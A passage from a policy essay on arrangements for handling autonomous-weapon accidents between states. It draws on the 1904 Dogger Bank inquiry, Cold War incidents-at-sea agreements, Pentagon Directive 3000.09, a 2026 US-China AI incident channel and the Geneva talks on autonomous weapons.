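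The experiments described here varied the weapon, the threat or the rival's behaviour, not what the owner said after an accident, so they cannot show whether an apology reduces support for retaliation. A suitable experiment would describe the same fatal strike to everyone and randomly vary whether the owner apologised, paid the families or opened the weapon's logs. Half the respondents could read that a person had fired and half that a machine had, to test whether each response reduces support for retaliation equally in both cases. To detect a difference of 10 percentage points four times out of five, the researchers would need roughly 390 people in each group they compare. It would be easy to recruit that many members of the public, but hard to recruit that many officials who might advise a leader on whether to strike back.

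## Agreements for handling incidents before they happen

Governments can agree before an accident on who will investigate it, whom to telephone and how their forces should behave near each other. When Russian warships killed British fishermen in the North Sea in 1904, the Hague Convention of 1899 already allowed the two governments to set up an international commission of inquiry to find out why. The Russian crews fired because they had misidentified their targets, and an autonomous weapon could start a crisis in the same way.

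### The Dogger Bank inquiry

Russia was at war with Japan, Britain's ally, and was sending its Baltic Fleet to the Pacific. Rumours of Japanese torpedo boats in the North Sea had made the crews nervous. On the evening of 21 October the repair ship *Kamchatka*, which had fallen behind, radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it. Soon after midnight the fleet's battleships came across trawlers from Hull on the Dogger Bank fishing ground and fired on them for about ten minutes. The shells sank one trawler, killed two fishermen and wounded six others. They also hit the Russian cruiser *Aurora* and fatally wounded its chaplain.

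Vice-Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky sailed on without helping the trawlers. British newspapers were furious, the Royal Navy prepared for war, and its cruisers shadowed the Russians off Spain. Tsar Nicholas II soon sent his regrets, but Rozhestvensky insisted that he had fired at two torpedo boats among the fishing fleet. Britain was sure there had been none, so even after the apology the two sides disagreed about what had happened.

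Under the Hague Convention, a commission of inquiry could only establish facts, and its report left both governments free to decide what to do. The convention also reserved the procedure for disputes that involved neither side's honour nor its vital interests. This dispute hardly met that condition, but Britain and Russia used the procedure anyway and widened their commission's task to cover all the circumstances, who was responsible and how much blame they deserved. The commission could hear witnesses and examine documents from both countries, but it could not punish anyone or order Russia to pay.

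The five commissioners were admirals from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary. In February 1905 they reported that there had been no torpedo boats near the trawlers. All but the Russian held that opening fire had been unjustified and that Rozhestvensky was responsible. The majority also regretted that he had not told neighbouring countries that the trawlers might need help. But the commissioners added that their findings did not discredit his military ability or his humanity. Russia paid about £65,000.

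Both governments could accept this outcome. Britain had a finding that its fishermen were innocent, and Russia could pay compensation without disgracing an admiral who was still on his way to fight Japan. The inquiry was only one reason they settled. Russia was in no position to fight another war, and France, Russia's ally and Britain's new friend, pressed both to settle. The inquiry helped mainly by giving the two governments an alternative to fighting while tempers cooled.

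A commission investigating an autonomous weapon would need software engineers as well as admirals. The admirals in Paris could ask an officer what he thought he had seen, but the engineers would have to rely on the weapon's logs. The weapon's owner would worry about exposing military secrets, as India probably did when it ignored Pakistan's request for a joint inquiry in 2022. Two governments could reduce that worry by choosing neutral engineers in advance and agreeing that the engineers would publish their conclusions but not the code. The commission would also have to work faster than the one in Paris, which reported four months after the shooting, because other copies of a faulty weapon might remain on patrol unless the owner grounded them.

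### Rules for rival forces

Joint inquiries deal with the aftermath of an incident, but the United States and the Soviet Union also tried to make incidents rarer. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft harassed each other at close range. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships on successive days in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which covers naval ships and military aircraft on and over the high seas.

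Under the agreement, ships must follow the international rules for preventing collisions, avoid manoeuvring through the other side's formations and stay far enough from any ship they are watching not to endanger it. They may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Pilots must approach with great caution and may not practise attacks on ships. Crews use international signals, and some extra ones devised by the two navies, to announce what they are about to do. Each government normally warns sailors and pilots three to five days before an activity that could endanger them, such as a missile test.

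After a collision or other damage, the navies exchange information through their attachés. The agreement also provides for an annual review, at which officers went through each side's complaints in private. Governments remained free to accuse each other in public, but the navies usually preferred to complain privately, where an officer could admit that a captain had behaved badly without embarrassing his government.

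The agreement did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail, and it set no minimum distance between them. It also did not settle the governments' disagreement about the right of passage through Soviet territorial waters, which led Soviet warships to deliberately bump two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. Still, the navies maintained the agreement through the worst years of the late Cold War, and several of America's allies signed similar ones with Moscow.

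The Dangerous Military Activities Agreement of June 1989 extended the idea to land and air forces. Admiral Crowe, who had reviewed the inquiry into Iran Air Flight 655 the year before, signed it for the United States. It covers four activities that might injure the other side's people or damage its equipment:

- entering the other country's territory unintentionally or because of *force majeure*
- using a laser in a way that could cause harm
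- hampering operations in a "special caution area", which the two sides designate together because both have forces there
- interfering harmfully with the other side's command and control networks

Of these, an accidental border crossing most resembles a stray weapon. When one happens, the two sides must try to end it peacefully, without threatening or using force, though each keeps its right of self-defence. The agreement's annexes list radio frequencies, standard phrases and visual signals that a lost crew and the forces that find it can use to communicate. Such procedures might have helped Captain Maultsby when he strayed over Chukotka in 1962. A joint commission of officers was to meet every year to review how the agreement was working.

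Both agreements suited governments that were rivals but at peace. They would not have stopped Russia from jamming Ukrainian drones in 2026, because countries at war interfere with each other's weapons on purpose.

### When no crew can answer

Diplomats call arrangements like these confidence-building measures. In *AI and International Security*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas describes them as flexible tools for reducing ambiguity and mistrust between states or preventing escalation. Puscas explains how an AI system's lack of robustness can cause a malfunction, which can then lead governments to miscalculate.

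In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, to set expectations for how autonomous military systems behave around other countries' forces. Some of the 1972 provisions would suit autonomous systems better than others.

| Provision | If the weapon is autonomous |
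|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance and do not simulate attacks | Carries over, because engineers can program the limits and the other side can see whether the weapon keeps to them |
| Announce dangerous activities in advance | Carries over, because an owner can announce a patrol area without revealing the target profile |
| Answer signals and radio calls | Fails unless the weapon recognises the signal or a person can answer for it |
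| Follow instructions after crossing a border by mistake | Fails without a control link, but the owner could program the weapon to turn back or disarm itself |
| Exchange information after an incident | Carries over if records survive |
| Hold a private annual review | Carries over, with engineers in the room |

Even the provisions that carry over must be adapted. The 1972 agreement requires pilots to be cautious, which relies on their professional judgement, but a machine needs a number. If two governments agreed that armed uncrewed boats must stay 1,000 metres from other ships, inspectors could test the rule and everyone could watch for violations. However, a rival that knew the distance could make the boats retreat by steering a patrol ship towards them. A published distance therefore works best when it binds both sides and neither boat has to give way indefinitely.

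Signals are harder to arrange. In 1962 Soviet controllers called Major Anderson's aircraft by radio and got no reply, and in 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes* treated an airliner's silence as suspicious. An autonomous weapon that cannot answer will look suspicious every time. Governments could agree on a signal that makes any autonomous weapon withdraw, but an enemy could then transmit it during a war to drive off an attack, so only the owner should be able to send such a command. The threatened country would have to telephone the owner to have the weapon recalled, which takes minutes that may not be available and requires a working link to the weapon.

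Markings or lights could at least show that a vessel has no crew, so that other ships don't wait for it to reply. They might also invite attack, since players in RAND's war game shot down uncrewed aircraft before anyone attacked a crewed ship. An agreement would need to treat damage to an uncrewed vessel as a serious incident too.

Compliance would also be hard to verify. When a captain breaks the 1972 rules, the other navy can see and photograph it, but other governments cannot observe how a weapon's software reacts to a rare situation until that situation arises. Governments could demonstrate the agreed behaviours to each other on a test range, though one successful demonstration would not prove that every later version of the software behaved the same way.

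### What the Pentagon requires of its own weapons

Governments can act alone to reduce the risk of accidents. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, aims to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that lead to unintended engagements, such as a strike on a neighbouring country caused by a faulty target profile.

The department revised the directive in January 2023. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That does not mean a person must approve each attack. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from an American think tank, stressed the same point about the original version, which set up a way for senior officials to approve or reject new weapons but required no person "in the loop" or "on the loop". The requirements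 that matter most after an accident are more specific:

- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary that adapts.
- The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask an operator for further instructions.
- Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and an interface that shows them what the system is doing.
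- If the weapon's behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, it must go through testing again.

The reference to the intended area was new in 2023, as the 2012 directive mentioned only time. Both limits address an old problem, which also arose with LOCAAS, a loitering weapon the American military developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. According to CNAS, it passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially with larger search areas or longer missions. A data link would have let an operator step in, but it would have added cost and given enemies something to attack.

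The advantage of a time limit over a limit on area is that it needs only a clock. A drone that flies at 150 kilometres an hour and disarms itself after 20 minutes can cover 50 kilometres at most, or about 67 with a tailwind of 50 kilometres an hour. If it starts 70 kilometres from the nearest border, it cannot carry a live warhead across, even if false satellite signals make it miscalculate its position. The method is useless for drones whose targets are hundreds of kilometres away, such as the ones Ukraine sends past the Baltic states.

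The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before they enter service, though the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or overwhelming attack are exempt. The exemption covers the automatic modes of the Patriot, which killed three friendly airmen in 2003. It makes some military sense, since a base under missile attack cannot wait for approvals, but the exempt weapons also have the worst public record of unintended engagements.

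The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons gives other governments no rights. It does not require the Pentagon to notify an injured state, share records or publish test results. The reviews it requires would still be useful evidence after an incident. If the United States claimed that a strike was an accident, it could point to the officials' review of the weapon and the limits they had set. If officials had waived the review, the injured state would have good reason to call the strike reckless.

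Other governments have made looser commitments. Britain says it opposes weapons that operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement, but it does not require that an operator be able to intervene at every moment. More than 50 states have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. Its commitments include being able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding, and neither Russia nor China endorsed it in its first two years.

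### A line between Washington and Beijing

The newest arrangement for telling a rival about a machine's error is between the United States and China. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks on AI and a separate communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents their statements side by side, and they are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where Beijing wrote "AI".

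The two governments have begun talks, but there is no public evidence that the channel is working. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led a first round in the United States in September, and that the two governments had scheduled the next for 27 November. In mid-November Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were establishing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Public statements did not explain who would staff it, which incidents would have to be reported or what should happen after an alert.

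In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentator 玉渊谭天 expected the November round to address these gaps, including how quickly each side must report, what information it must share and what happens if it does not. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who pointed out that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber-attack shutting down a hospital.

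None of these examples is a weapon. Bessent has described the channel as covering serious incidents that involve a country's AI models, so it might not cover a drone that strayed because of a faulty map or satellite receiver. It might also exclude the Harpy and similar weapons, which can choose targets without AI. A definition based on what happened would be safer than one based on the technology, because the owner may not know for days whether the software was at fault. Each side could promise to call whenever one of its uncrewed weapons attacks an unintended target or is about to enter the other's territory.

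It also matters who answers the line at each end. Naval officers ran the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and could speak for the ships involved. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent lead their countries' trade negotiations, from which the AI talks have grown. A treasury official who receives an alert at night would have to find someone who knows where the forces are. A line is also of little use in a crisis if one government regards answering it as a concession. American and Chinese commanders have had military lines for years, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

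Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general and has Xi calling for AI always to remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

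Even a strict version of the understanding would not cover most accidents. The Patriot crews were involved in their shots, and a single patrol drone firing at a fishing boat is not a major military operation until the other side responds. The understanding would help if it kept people in charge of that response.

### Two more years in Geneva

Most governments want rules that apply to everyone. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

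In 2019, states agreed that "human responsibility" for decisions about using weapons "must be retained", according to CNAS. A group of governmental experts then worked on a longer text. The group's final report, completed in September 2026, sets out "elements for an instrument", according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) adds that the experts reached consensus on the elements but did not decide whether they should become law.

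Drafts that the experts discussed in 2024 and 2025 show how such an instrument could apply to attacks that no one ordered. They would have had states limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operations, including through mechanisms that make it deactivate or destroy itself. They also affirmed that states remain responsible for breaches of the law, and they covered how possible violations should be reported and investigated. But a state would be investigating its own forces. The injured state would not get the kind of seat on the inquiry that Britain had in 1905, or a right to see the weapon's records.

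The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press, about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Early on Saturday, the members agreed to two more years of work. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate", so the conference chose the word "develop". The experts will draw up an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could be that of a binding protocol.

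Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrictions on the rest. It also reminded governments that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called the month before for an instrument to be negotiated.

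Treaty supporters argue that states will not keep voluntary promises once their armed forces depend on these weapons. Human Rights Watch and its partners warn of unlawful killings and weaker accountability, and accuse some states of using the consensus rule to prevent progress. Their case is strongest for unpredictable weapons, because a government cannot credibly assure its neighbours about a weapon it does not understand itself. But many supporters have no such weapons and would give up little by banning them.

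The United States has long argued that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, that states should apply it through national measures such as Directive 3000.09, and that better targeting could save civilians. CNAS supports the last point with an analysis of American operations in Afghanistan. About half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused there came from misidentified targets, and people made most of those mistakes. This is a serious argument against a general ban, but it is less reassuring to a neighbouring state, because even if a weapon makes fewer mistakes on average, every copy of it may make the same one.

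Russia also considers existing law sufficient. It has argued that states have no agreed definition of these weapons, that each state should decide how to keep them under human control, and that autonomy can make attacks more accurate. The lack of a definition was an obstacle for years, but the experts' agreement on elements weakens this argument. Russia is using increasingly autonomous drones in Ukraine, so it has an interest in avoiding limits on them. Ukraine's supporters have an interest in limits that would not hamper Ukraine's defence.

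If the main owners of autonomous weapons refused to join a binding treaty, it would do little for a country hit by one of their weapons. A weaker text that they accepted might at least commit them to deactivation mechanisms and investigations. These states could also agree on rules of conduct without waiting for the talks in Geneva. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement while they were still building more weapons, and it did not require either navy to give any up.
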